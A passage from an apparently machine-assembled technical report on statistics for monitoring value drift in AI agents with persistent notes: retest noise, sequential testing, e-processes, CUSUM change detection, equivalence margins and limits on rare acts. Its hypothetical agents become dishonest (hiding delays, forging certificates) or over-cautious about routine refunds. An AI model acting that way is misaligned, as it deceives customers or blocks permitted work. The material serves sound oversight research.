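Copies in the writing-alone condition made the same number of model calls as the discussion group but never heard from another copy. They drifted more than the briefs-only group by 0.69 and 0.71, about three-quarters of the effect of discussion. The remaining differences between the discussion and writing-alone groups, 0.23 and 0.20, were not significant ($p = 0.14$ and 0.39). Most of the shift may therefore come from producing and storing a lot of text, and the study has too few runs to show that hearing from other copies adds anything.

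The evidence that discussion makes copies statistically dependent is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The average answer can shift without the copies in a run becoming more alike. The highest ICC, 0.129, came from a condition in which the copies never interacted, and the two discussion groups had ICCs of −0.079 and 0.034. Estimates from five to eight runs are very rough, so they don't show independence either. The run is still the right unit of analysis, so if the supplier deploys ten agents that share one set of notes, they count as one run. Agents that read each other's messages can influence each other even when a small study doesn't detect it.

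### Scores that cannot fall below zero

The copies in the briefs-only condition answered an identical prompt twice, with no discussion in between, so their drift scores of 0.76 and 0.71 were only noise. The scores measure absolute change, which any noise makes positive, as with the distances in the investment study. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, the scores in this condition fell to exactly zero.

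If a measured change is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$, or about $0.8s$. For the supplier's sampling error of 0.04, this gives 0.032, which is the retest floor from the previous section.

Subtracting this noise floor underestimates the true change. With a true fall of 0.05 and the same noise, the average absolute change is about 0.054, because noise rarely reverses the sign of a larger change and so adds little to its average absolute value. Subtracting 0.032 leaves 0.022, less than half the true fall. This may be one reason the effect of discussion grew from 0.92 to 1.23 in the grant scenario at temperature zero.

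Setting negative scores to zero, as the trading experiments did, creates a similar bias. If the paired difference between the baseline and the test run is pure noise with standard deviation $s$, the average of the truncated score is

$$E[\max(0, X)] = \int_0^\infty x\, \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2s^2}\, dx = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4s.$$

More runs don't remove this bias and only make the wrong value look more certain. With 20 runs of pure noise, the average truncated score has a standard error of about $0.13s$, so the typical result lies three standard errors above zero and looks like clear evidence of drift. The bias can't explain the scores above 0.5 that some trading agents had under pressure, but it could produce small positive scores in agents that did not drift.

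The remedy is to keep the sign of each change until after averaging. Zheng and colleagues also report signed changes for each trait. Compared with briefs alone, discussion in the grant scenario raised extraversion by 0.30 and neuroticism by 0.36, and all eight discussion runs differed in the same direction. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce such agreement on a trait chosen in advance, but these two were the clearest of ten results.

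A signed average can miss drift in opposite directions. If half of the supplier's runs become more honest by 0.05 and the other half less honest by 0.05, the average change is zero. The measured changes would still have a standard deviation of about 0.064, compared with 0.04 from sampling noise alone. The experimenters should therefore report both the average change and how much the runs differ, because a customer deals with only one of these agents.

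## Repeated checks and tests for the moment of change

The supplier's experimenters test their agent every five days and see each result as it arrives. If the score looks bad on day 25, they will want to act then rather than wait until day 60. But each extra look is another chance to mistake noise for drift, so using a 5% threshold at every look pushes the overall false-alarm rate above 5%.

### Stopping at the first significant result

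Optional stopping means letting the results decide when a study ends. *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates what happens when a researcher retests all the data so far after each new batch and stops at the first $p$ below 0.05. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces the 1969 figures for normally distributed data. The figure for five looks at the data comes from a simulation in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998).

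| Looks at the data | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

A course text, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, also found a false-positive rate of 19% for ten looks in 10,000 simulated trials. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives 19% for five looks, which seems to be a mistake. The rate keeps rising with more looks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who never stops checking is certain to see a significant result eventually.

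The supplier's false-alarm rate over its twelve later checks depends on what the experimenters compare. If they pool all answers so far and compare them with all reference answers so far, as in the classical calculation, the rate is about 21%. If they compare each new score with the day-0 score, it is about 32%. If they compare each new score with a reference tested on the same day, it is 46%, because the twelve comparisons share no data and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The same-day reference is still the better comparison, but it needs a stricter threshold.

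### Spending the false-alarm budget

Medical statisticians dealt with this problem first, because they may have to stop a trial early if one treatment is clearly better. Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold at every look, which is $p < 0.0158$ for five looks. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts very strict and relaxes, with thresholds of 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417. In Skovlund's simulations, five looks with Pocock's thresholds lowered a planned power of 80% to 72%, while the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds barely lowered it. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a study of website experiments, likewise found that O'Brien-Fleming thresholds raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519.

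Both methods assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. A trial of the drug propranolol in 3,837 heart-attack patients showed why this is awkward. Its monitoring board planned seven looks, met when the calendar allowed, and stopped the trial at the sixth, almost a year early. Critics pointed out that the looks had not been evenly spaced. DeMets and Lan (1994) describe in *Interim Analysis* the method they developed in response, called alpha spending. The researchers fix in advance how much of the 5% they may have used by the time a fraction $t$ of the data is in. Two common choices, which approximate the O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock thresholds, are

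$$\alpha_1(t) = 2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{t}}\right), \qquad \alpha_2(t) = 0.05\,\ln\big(1 + (e-1)\,t\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the supplier's pooled comparison, they give:

| Day | Share of the data | Spent so far, $\alpha_1$ | Spent so far, $\alpha_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
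| 60 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At each look, the experimenters set the threshold so that the total chance of a false alarm by that look equals the amount spent. They can add an unplanned look on day 33 without breaking the guarantee, provided they don't add it because the results are close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan cite a worst-case calculation in which deliberately timing the looks doubled the false-alarm rate, though with the usual spending functions the increase was no larger than could occur by accident.

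Alpha spending needs a planned total, because $t$ is a fraction of it. A company that intends to run its agent indefinitely has no planned total.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process, like those in Li's judge monitor, needs neither a schedule nor an end date. It is a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, averages at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop. One can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. Ville's inequality then limits how often the gambler gets rich by luck:

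$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and this happens with probability $q$. The average final wealth is at least $20q$ and can't exceed 1, so $q$ is at most 0.05.

For the supplier, the experimenters can bet by giving the same conflict to a copy of the agent with its current notes and to a reference with the day-0 notes. If both make the same choice, the wealth stays the same. If only the agent makes the less honest or cautious choice, they multiply the wealth by 1.2, and if only the reference does, they multiply it by 0.8. If the notes have no effect, these two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. The experimenters raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

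If the agent is worse in 60% of the pairs that differ, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$$

per differing pair. Reaching 20 takes roughly $\ln 20 / 0.0201 \approx 149$ of them. This case closely matches an agent that scores 0.73 against a reference that scores 0.80. If all conflicts are equally hard, the two differ in 36% of pairs, and the agent is worse in 60% of those. The experimenters would need about 410 pairs in all, or just over two checks of 200.

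A single test of fixed size needs about 150 differing pairs for 80% power. The betting test raises an alarm within about 120 pairs half of the time, but it needs about 220 to do so 80% of the time. If the experimenters stop at the alarm, the betting test therefore tends to need fewer answers than the fixed-size test, but it needs more if they are unlucky.

The size of the bet also matters. If the true fall is 0.05, the agent is worse in only 57% of differing pairs, and a test with the same multipliers needs about 350 differing pairs, or five checks. If the fall is below about 0.034, the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. The experimenters can avoid this by dividing their starting wealth among several bet sizes, or by adjusting each bet to the earlier results. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, tests with adjusted bets generally detected faults more often than tests with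 fixed bets.

Testing pair by pair is an old idea. Ludbrook describes a method that Abraham Wald devised for testing munitions in the Second World War. Ludbrook used it to compare a mineral solution with rainwater for cut roses, recording which rose in each pair kept its petals longer. The solution won ten of the first eleven decided pairs, and the test stopped there at the 5% level. A gambler who staked half the starting wealth on each liquid, with each stake multiplied by 1.8 after a win and by 0.2 after a loss, would also have reached 20 times the starting wealth at the eleventh pair.

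### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value at once. Experimenters construct one by running a separate betting test against every possible value and keeping the values whose test has not reached 20.

Suppose the agent is worse in 64 of the first 100 differing pairs. An ordinary 95% interval for the true share runs from 55% to 73% and excludes 50%, so it looks like evidence of a change. If the experimenters instead build a 95% confidence sequence by spreading their bets evenly over all possible shares, the interval runs from 48% to 78% and includes 50%. It is wider because the confidence sequence remains valid even if the experimenters check the results after every pair.

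*CELEUS* (2026) applies confidence sequences to scoring language models when each grade is expensive, for example because a person has to assign it. A small model first predicts all the grades, and the method then collects real grades mainly where the prediction seems uncertain. It removes the bias from this selection by correcting for each item's chance of being chosen. Grading stops once the interval is 0.05 wide.

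In a simulated test, intervals from the earlier method Cer-Eval missed the true value 16.1% of the time at the stopping point, although the intended limit was 5%. The methods based on e-processes missed it 2.1% to 3.0% of the time. On three real datasets, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer grades than a standard e-process. On one of them, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the median was 3,242 grades instead of 8,144.

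The guarantee assumes that the tested model stays fixed throughout. A saved copy of the agent doesn't change during a check, so CELEUS can make each of the supplier's checks cheaper. But pooling grades from day 5 and day 60 into one interval would average over the change the experimenters are looking for.

### Which null hypothesis the alarm rejects

The betting test compares one agent with its reference, so its null hypothesis is that this run is unchanged. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show that memory causes drift on average.

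Suppose agents of this design have no average drift, but chance divergence gives their true changes a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the previous section. Half of all runs then end up truly worse than the reference, and with enough answers and suitable bet sizes, the alarm will sound for nearly all of these. A study of one run would therefore report a fall about half the time, even though the design has no tendency to produce one. Ville's inequality still holds, because each alarm is correct about its own run, but it is a mistake to treat that alarm as a finding about the design. Using an e-process makes this mistake easier, because it encourages experimenters to keep collecting answers from the same run until the alarm sounds.

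To support a claim about the design, the bets must be on runs instead of answers. The outcome of each bet is whether a finished run scored below its reference on day 60. The bet is fair if runs with no average drift are as likely to end above the reference as below it. With an average fall of 0.05 and 200 answers per score, about 81% of runs would end below. The best multipliers are then about 1.62 for a run that ends below and 0.38 for one that ends above, and it takes roughly 15 runs to raise the alarm, compared with 11 to 13 in a study of fixed size. If all the runs start on the same day, stopping early saves little because their results arrive together.

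### Dependence between checks

The odds have to be fair given everything that has happened before, and shared causes can break this condition. If the provider caches an answer and returns it five times, the experimenters count one outcome as five. If an outage cuts off long prompts for an hour, the agent with 60 days of notes may fail many questions in a row while the reference does not.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* that different random seeds don't make runs independent if the runs share a cache, a provider's internal state or a source of randomness in the grading. Their method ranks models over repeated runs of a benchmark. It divides the questions into blocks, allows any dependence within a block, and assumes independence only between blocks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it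 separated 41 of 45 pairs of models after two complete runs, using 67% fewer runs than the best competing method. A ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases.

If there is no good reason to assume that blocks are independent, Gao and colleagues recommend treating each complete run as one block. Detection can then be very slow. Suppose the supplier makes one bet per check and multiplies the wealth by 1 plus the average fall across the 200 pairs. A steady fall of 0.07 then takes about 45 checks to trigger the alarm, compared with just over two when every pair counts separately. Treating each conflict as a block is a reasonable compromise if the supplier suspects dependence only between repeated answers to the same conflict.

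The order of the questions can also cause false alarms. Suppose the notes make the agent less honest about delays and more honest about prices by equal amounts, so its average score is unchanged. If every check starts with the questions about delays, the wealth may pass 20 before the questions about prices bring it down again. Gao and colleagues found that methods that treat benchmark questions as a random stream could produce a false winner in this kind of situation. Giving every conflict the same stake and looking at the wealth only after a complete pass through all of them fixes this.

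### Finding the moment of change

The plain betting test also works poorly when an agent changes late, because the gambler loses money before the change. Suppose the supplier's agent is unchanged until day 30 and then falls by 0.07. By then, the two agents have differed in about 384 pairs, and with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 the wealth has typically shrunk to about 0.0004. Growing from there to 20 takes about 540 more differing pairs. Collecting that many would take more than seven checks, and only six checks remain.

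A change-point test allows for an unknown starting date. The best known is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. Let $d_k$ be how far the agent's score lies below the same-day reference at check $k$. The CUSUM is

$$S_k = \max(0,\ S_{k-1} + d_k - a), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_k$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $a$ is usually half the change one wants to detect. For a fall of 0.05, it is 0.025. Good scores can't build up credit that hides a later fall, because the sum never goes below zero. Take $h = 0.12$ and an agent whose true score falls just after day 30:

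| Day | Fall $d_k$ | Fall minus 0.025 | $S_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.03 | −0.055 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.00 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 25 | −0.02 | −0.045 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 35 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| 45 | 0.07 | 0.045 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.125 (alarm) |

None of the individual falls exceeds 0.078, the threshold for a single comparison, so the change is detectable only in the cumulative sum. The last day the sum was zero, day 25, is also an estimate of when the change began, though in this case it is one check too early. The experimenters can now read the notes from the days after it.

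Two averages describe how well such a test works. The average run length is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the mean time from a real change to the alarm. With a standard error of 0.04 per comparison, a standard approximation gives this CUSUM an average run length of about 225 checks, or three years, and a delay of about 5.4 checks for a fall of 0.05. Raising $h$ lengthens both. A false alarm can come much earlier than the average, with a chance of over 20% in the first 60 checks and about 4% in the supplier's twelve checks.

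These figures assume normally distributed noise of known size. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method that doesn't need this assumption. An e-detector combines many e-processes, one for each possible starting date (reviewed in *Sequential change-point detection*, 2022). In one version, the gambler puts one new dollar into play before every pair and leaves the earlier winnings in. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to hold more than the total put in. The alarm goes off once the gambler holds at least $c$ dollars. The average amount put in before a false alarm must therefore be at least $c$ dollars, which takes at least $c$ pairs on average.

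A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 pairs before a false alarm, which is less than one check. To match the CUSUM's 225 checks, with about 64 differing pairs in each, the threshold has to be about 14,400. A fall of 0.07 then takes between six and seven checks to detect, compared with 3.3 for the CUSUM. Waiting about twice as long seems worthwhile mainly when the experimenters don't know how noisy their scores are or plan to monitor for years.

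For a study with a fixed end, Zhou and colleagues use a version that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. They divide one dollar among the possible starting dates instead of adding new dollars. If the supplier gives each of its twelve checks a twelfth of the starting wealth, the share that starts after day 30 has to grow 240-fold. This takes about 270 differing pairs, so this version typically raises the alarm by day 50, while the plain test typically would not have raised it by day 60.

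### A sudden step or a slow ramp

CUSUMs suit sudden changes, such as the collapse of the customer-service agent after round 60 or the shifts within 25 steps in *CONTEXTECHO*. Slow drift is harder for them to detect. If the supplier's agent declines steadily by 0.05 over 60 days, the decline is smaller than the allowance until day 30, so the first half of the study adds nothing to the sum. Without noise, $S_k$ would reach only 0.0875 by day 60, and the alarm would sound on day 70 if the decline continued.

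A trend test fits a straight line to all the differences. The agent and its reference are identical on day 0, so the line can start at zero, unlike the line in the previous section. The estimated 60-day change then has a standard error of about 0.019, half that of an estimate from the last check alone. The table gives the chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 by day 60 in one run. The first three methods use a single one-sided test at the 5% level on day 60. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

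| Method | Steady decline | Step just after day 30 | Step before day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last check only | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Average of all twelve checks | 76% | 70% | over 99% |
| Line from zero | 84% | 87% | 98% |
| CUSUM | 63% | 75% | 96% |

The trend test does better than the CUSUM in all three cases, but its result is available only on day 60. A CUSUM would detect the early step after 27 days on average. An experiment that only needs to establish whether drift occurred should use the trend test, while an operator who might need to intervene should use the CUSUM or run both. Running both requires dividing the 5% false-positive rate between them, and repeating the trend test during the study requires dividing it among the repeats.

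As before, a straight line misjudges an early step. Here it would put the 60-day fall at 0.072 instead of 0.05.

### Choosing questions from earlier answers

An agent may change only in one kind of situation, for example when a long-standing customer asks about a delay. The average over 40 conflicts might then barely change. If evaluators follow up suspicious answers with more questions of the same kind, ordinary statistical tests are not valid for those questions.

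Zhou and colleagues designed their method for such searches. They define a failure mode as a type of input that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases and on which the system's average score is below a set threshold. An auditor repeatedly chooses a type of input to bet against, sees the result and chooses again. The auditor places every bet before seeing the answer, so the 5% guarantee holds for any search strategy.

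One test of the method used a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' living conditions from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the agreement threshold set at 83%, an automatic auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation with science questions, an auditor that was given the weak spot in advance could establish the failure with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with a fixed plan often missed the failure and passed the system.

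The supplier's experimenters could bet in the same way on the types of conflict where their agent seems worse than its reference. An alarm would mean that the agent is worse on some type of conflict, which is a weaker claim than that its average has fallen by 0.05. The experimenters need the comparison with the reference because a persistent enough search will find weak spots that the agent already had on day 0.

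### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Some statisticians reject the premise that data should be interpreted using error rates over imagined repetitions of an experiment. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued that researchers should instead follow the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence lies entirely in how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. If the agent was worse in 64 of 100 differing pairs, the ratio of those probabilities is the same whether the experimenters had planned 100 pairs or stopped because the result looked good. Bayesians generally agree, since they combine the same probabilities with a prior, the degree of belief they held beforehand.

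Frequentists reply that a stopping rule changes how often a procedure leads to false conclusions. Someone who starts with a flat prior and stops as soon as a 95% Bayesian interval excludes zero will, given enough time, report a change in almost every agent that hasn't changed. A Bayesian can answer that the prior is at fault, because it treats a change of exactly zero as practically impossible. This is fair, but the result then depends on a choice of prior that other people may dispute.

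Frequentists and Bayesians differ in principle, but in practice they can monitor the same number, the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For the 64 pairs, the hypothesis that every share is equally likely predicted the data about six times as well as the hypothesis that the share is exactly 50%. This Bayes factor is also the wealth of a gambler who spreads bets evenly over all shares, as in the confidence sequence above. It is therefore an e-process, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the share is 50%.

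A company that monitors hundreds of agents needs to know how many false alarms it will have to investigate, which is a frequentist question. Once an alarm has sounded, the company also wants to know how likely it is that this agent has changed, which depends on the prior probability of change. A Bayes factor of 20 makes a change 95% likely if half of all agents change, but only 17% likely if one in a hundred does.

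Stopping at an alarm also exaggerates the size of the effect, because the alarm tends to sound when noise has made the effect look large. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. Doctors can't rerun a patient's treatment to correct this, but the supplier's experimenters can put new questions to the saved copy of the agent that triggered the alarm and estimate the fall from those answers alone.

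## Showing that an agent's values stayed stable

If the supplier's experimenters compare two arms of five runs each and find no significant difference, they haven't shown that the agents' values were stable. A study of this size would miss a true fall of 0.05 more than 70% of the time. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) that a non-significant result can occur because there is no meaningful difference, or because the study had too little data or too much noise to detect one. Treating such a result as proof of stability also rewards weak studies, since a study with fewer runs is less likely to find a significant difference.

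*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends a test designed to show that any change is too small to matter. The experimenters set a margin in advance, equal to the smallest change of interest (0.05 for the supplier), and test whether the data rule out changes that large or larger.

### Two one-sided tests

The method became established in drug research, where a company may need to show that the body absorbs two formulations of a drug equally well. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987) compared two ways of doing this. The power approach accepts equivalence if the difference isn't significant and the study had an estimated power of at least 80%. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) accepts equivalence if it rejects the null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin.

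Let $d$ be the estimated fall in the value score, $SE$ its standard error and $m$ the margin. At the 5% level, the experimenters can claim equivalence if

$$\frac{m - d}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m + d}{SE} > 1.645.$$

The first condition rules out a fall of $m$ or more, and the second rules out a rise of $m$ or more. Both hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval, $d \pm 1.645\,SE$, lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side (*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, 2026). Some guides, such as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), are stricter and require the whole 95% interval to lie within the margin.

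With 21 runs per arm, the standard error is about 0.0175, so the 90% interval extends about 0.029 to each side of the estimate.

| Estimated fall | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.019 to 0.039 | −0.024 to 0.044 | Equivalent |
| 0.03 | 0.001 to 0.059 | −0.004 to 0.064 | Neither equivalent nor different |
| 0.04 | 0.011 to 0.069 | 0.006 to 0.074 | Different, but perhaps by less than 0.05 |
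| 0.09 | 0.061 to 0.119 | 0.056 to 0.124 | Different by more than 0.05 |

An estimated fall of 0.03 leaves the question open, and only more data can settle it. Under the power approach, this result would count as stable because the study has about 82% power and the difference isn't significant. So would any estimated fall up to 0.034. If the true fall were 0.05, the power approach would wrongly indicate stability 18% of the time, compared with 5% for TOST. The power approach also makes stability harder to show as estimates become more precise. With 84 runs per arm, an estimated fall of 0.02 would be significant and so wouldn't count as stable, even though the 90% interval (0.006 to 0.034) lies well inside the margin.

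A small but real difference can therefore be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (a program that organizes a model's work). Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant but fell within the preregistered equivalence margin of 2 points. The supplier's study could produce such a result only with 34 or more runs per arm.

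Showing equivalence takes many runs. With 21 runs per arm, the chance of showing it is 78% if the two arms truly don't differ and 52% if they truly differ by 0.02. With five runs per arm, the 90% interval extends 0.059 to each side of the estimate, so no result could show equivalence.

The meaning of an equivalent result depends on the comparison. Only one of the supplier's two arms kept its notes about cancelled orders, so equivalence between the arms would mean that those notes made little difference on average, even if both arms had drifted. To claim that the agents stayed as they were on day 0, the experimenters have to compare them with the day-0 reference. Eleven runs with fresh reference answers give a standard error of 0.017, so nearly the same thresholds apply.

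### When only a fall matters

If the supplier would welcome a more honest agent, it needs to meet only the first of the two conditions, which is a non-inferiority test. With 21 runs per arm, an estimated rise of 0.04 would fail the equivalence test but pass the non-inferiority test. If there is no true difference, 80% power requires 16 runs per arm for non-inferiority and 22 for equivalence.

Experimenters who use a one-sided test have to choose its direction before they see the data, and they need a reason to ignore the other direction. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, tested only for a negative correlation because the original study had found one. The case is less clear for the supplier, whose score counts cautious choices as well as honest ones. An agent that becomes more cautious may start asking permission for every routine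 refund, so a two-sided test suits caution better, even if a one-sided test is enough for honesty.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The best way to start choosing a margin is to consider the consequences of a change. If the supplier's agent faces 400 value conflicts a month, a fall of 0.05 means 20 more dishonest or careless choices each month. The supplier can estimate how many complaints and lost customers those choices would cause, and decide whether that is acceptable. Gringras justified the 2-point margin in a similar way, as the smallest difference that could affect a decision to deploy a model.

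Another way to set the smallest difference that matters is to find out what people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives this difference as 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale for patients with lower back pain, because that is where they begin to say they feel "slightly better". The supplier could show its staff batches of emails from agents with different scores and find the smallest difference in score that they object to. Customers would be poor judges, because they can't notice a delay that nobody mentioned.

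The supplier can also use differences it already accepts to decide how much drift is tolerable. If it switches between two approved models whose scores differ by 0.04, it has little reason to call a drift of 0.03 intolerable. This argument is weaker if the supplier accepted the switch because the new model was cheaper, or never measured the difference.

Basing the margin on a limit on cumulative change is the most demanding choice. If the supplier can tolerate a fall of 0.05 over a year, the fall in each of about six 60-day periods can be no more than 0.008. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so showing equivalence within 0.008 would take nearly 800 runs per arm.

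Measurement noise is a weaker basis for a margin than any of these, although *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* accepts a known noise floor as a justification. A noisier test would then have a wider margin, so experimenters could make stability easier to claim by measuring carelessly. The noise floor limits what a study can detect, but it has no bearing on how much dishonesty a customer should tolerate. The brain-stimulation study used a related rule, "small telescopes", which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If an earlier study had reported drift from five runs per arm, this margin would be about 0.054. A result within it would show that any drift was too small for the earlier study to detect reliably, but drift of that size might still matter.

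Sometimes researchers find no good basis for choosing an equivalence margin. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which compared two survey waves in 43 countries, used a conventional margin of 0.10 standard deviations and explained why. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points in an experiment on 40 tasks and recorded no reason for it based on costs or power. Its two estimates were −10.0 and −9.6 points, at or close to the margin, so the equivalence tests gave $p$-values of 0.50 and 0.47.

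Reporting equivalence results at several margins lets readers use the one that matters to them. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) audited a system whose agents pass each other their stored internal states instead of text. The main margin was 2.8 points, the overall gain claimed for the system. All seven comparisons showed equivalence at that margin, six at 2 points, four at 1.5, two at 1 and none at 0.5.

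### Margins chosen after the data

An experimenter who has seen an interval from −0.019 to 0.039 can always find a margin that contains it. Calling the agents "equivalent within 0.04" would be circular, because nobody had decided that 0.04 was small enough. The experimenters can still report an exclusion bound, which is the smallest margin the result would have passed:

$$m^* = |d| + 1.645\,SE.$$

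The data rule out a change larger than 0.039 at the 5% level. It remains unclear whether a smaller change, such as 0.038, would matter.

Zhang and Yang, who compared old and new versions of judge models, use this wording for their null results. Their bounds ranged from 0.143 to 0.427 standard deviations, and they treat the widest as inconclusive. In *PRISM* (2026), a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 percentage points after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the study labels the analysis exploratory and stresses that nobody had established 7 points as negligible. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests based on e-values that can protect the error rate when the margin is chosen this way, though researchers still need a reason to consider differences within that margin negligible.

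### Equivalence on average, and differences underneath

In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues had 47 people rate the answers of ten models to 62 questions. The paper uses "drift" to mean distance from an expert's reference answer, not change over time. Eight models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these models were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, and 24 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 3.

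Aledhari and colleagues justify the 5 points by comparing them with the gap between these eight models and the two best ones, which they say is 30 to 48 points across subjects. However, they report a gap of only 19 points in professional knowledge. A large gap between the two groups of models also doesn't show that a 5-point difference is harmless.

The passes are hard to reconcile with the published confidence intervals. Llama and DeepSeek differed by 2.9 points. If the test was unpaired, as the methods section states, the 90% interval for that difference would extend about 3.7 points to each side, putting its upper end well above 5. A paired test could explain the passes, because the models tended to do badly on the same questions, which would make the paired intervals much narrower.

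The supplier's experimenters could use the same test on scores from days 0 and 60, but the averages can be equivalent even when scores have changed in particular situations or for particular agents. In Gringras's study, two of the three scaffolds passed on the pooled average, but only 4 of 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks showed equivalence. The third scaffold lowered one model's score on a test of resistance to flattery by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8.

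A failed equivalence test can mean either that something changed or that the result is inconclusive. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) predicted that essay-scoring models' agreement with reference scores would stay the same after version updates. None of the five updates passed the equivalence test. In four, the 90% interval for the change excluded zero, showing that agreement had changed, while the fifth was inconclusive.

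### When the test cannot register a change

Scores can also be equivalent because the test cannot detect the difference. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score coherent translations and documents stitched together from several systems' work, using a method that had no place to record inconsistency between passages. The average scores were 86.1 and 86.9 out of 100, equivalent within the margin of 3 points. But when readers compared matched passages side by side and chose the one that read like a single translator's work, they picked the coherent version 87.3% of the time.

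The supplier's scoring rule has a similar weakness. It records whether the agent disclosed a delay, so an agent that starts mentioning delays only in the last line of a long email could keep its score of 0.80.

A positive control is a case with a known effect, used to check that a test can detect it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, and an equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points on the study's measure of discrimination. A model trained to notice such changes scored almost perfectly when given the same task, which showed that the task could detect the ability. As a positive control, the supplier's experimenters could give some copies notes designed to make them slightly evasive and check that those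 copies' scores fall.

### Rare and severe acts

An average is also a poor guide to rare acts with severe consequences, so such acts need their own limit. If the agent forges a delivery certificate in one of 200 answers, its score falls by at most 0.005, a tenth of the margin.

Suppose they never occur in $n$ independent tests. The largest rate $p$ that the data don't rule out at the 5% level satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, this gives

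$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. The 21 runs in one arm produce 4,200 answers on day 60. If none contains a forgery, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,400. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the experimenters would need 30,000 answers without a single forgery.

If forging depends on what an agent has written in its notes, the relevant sample size is 21, the number of runs. Even with no forgeries in any of them, up to 13% of agents of this design could still become willing to forge. This limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Thousands of conflicts in which the agent has no reason to forge anything provide no evidence of what it would do if it had one.

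### Why 60 stable days do not cover a year

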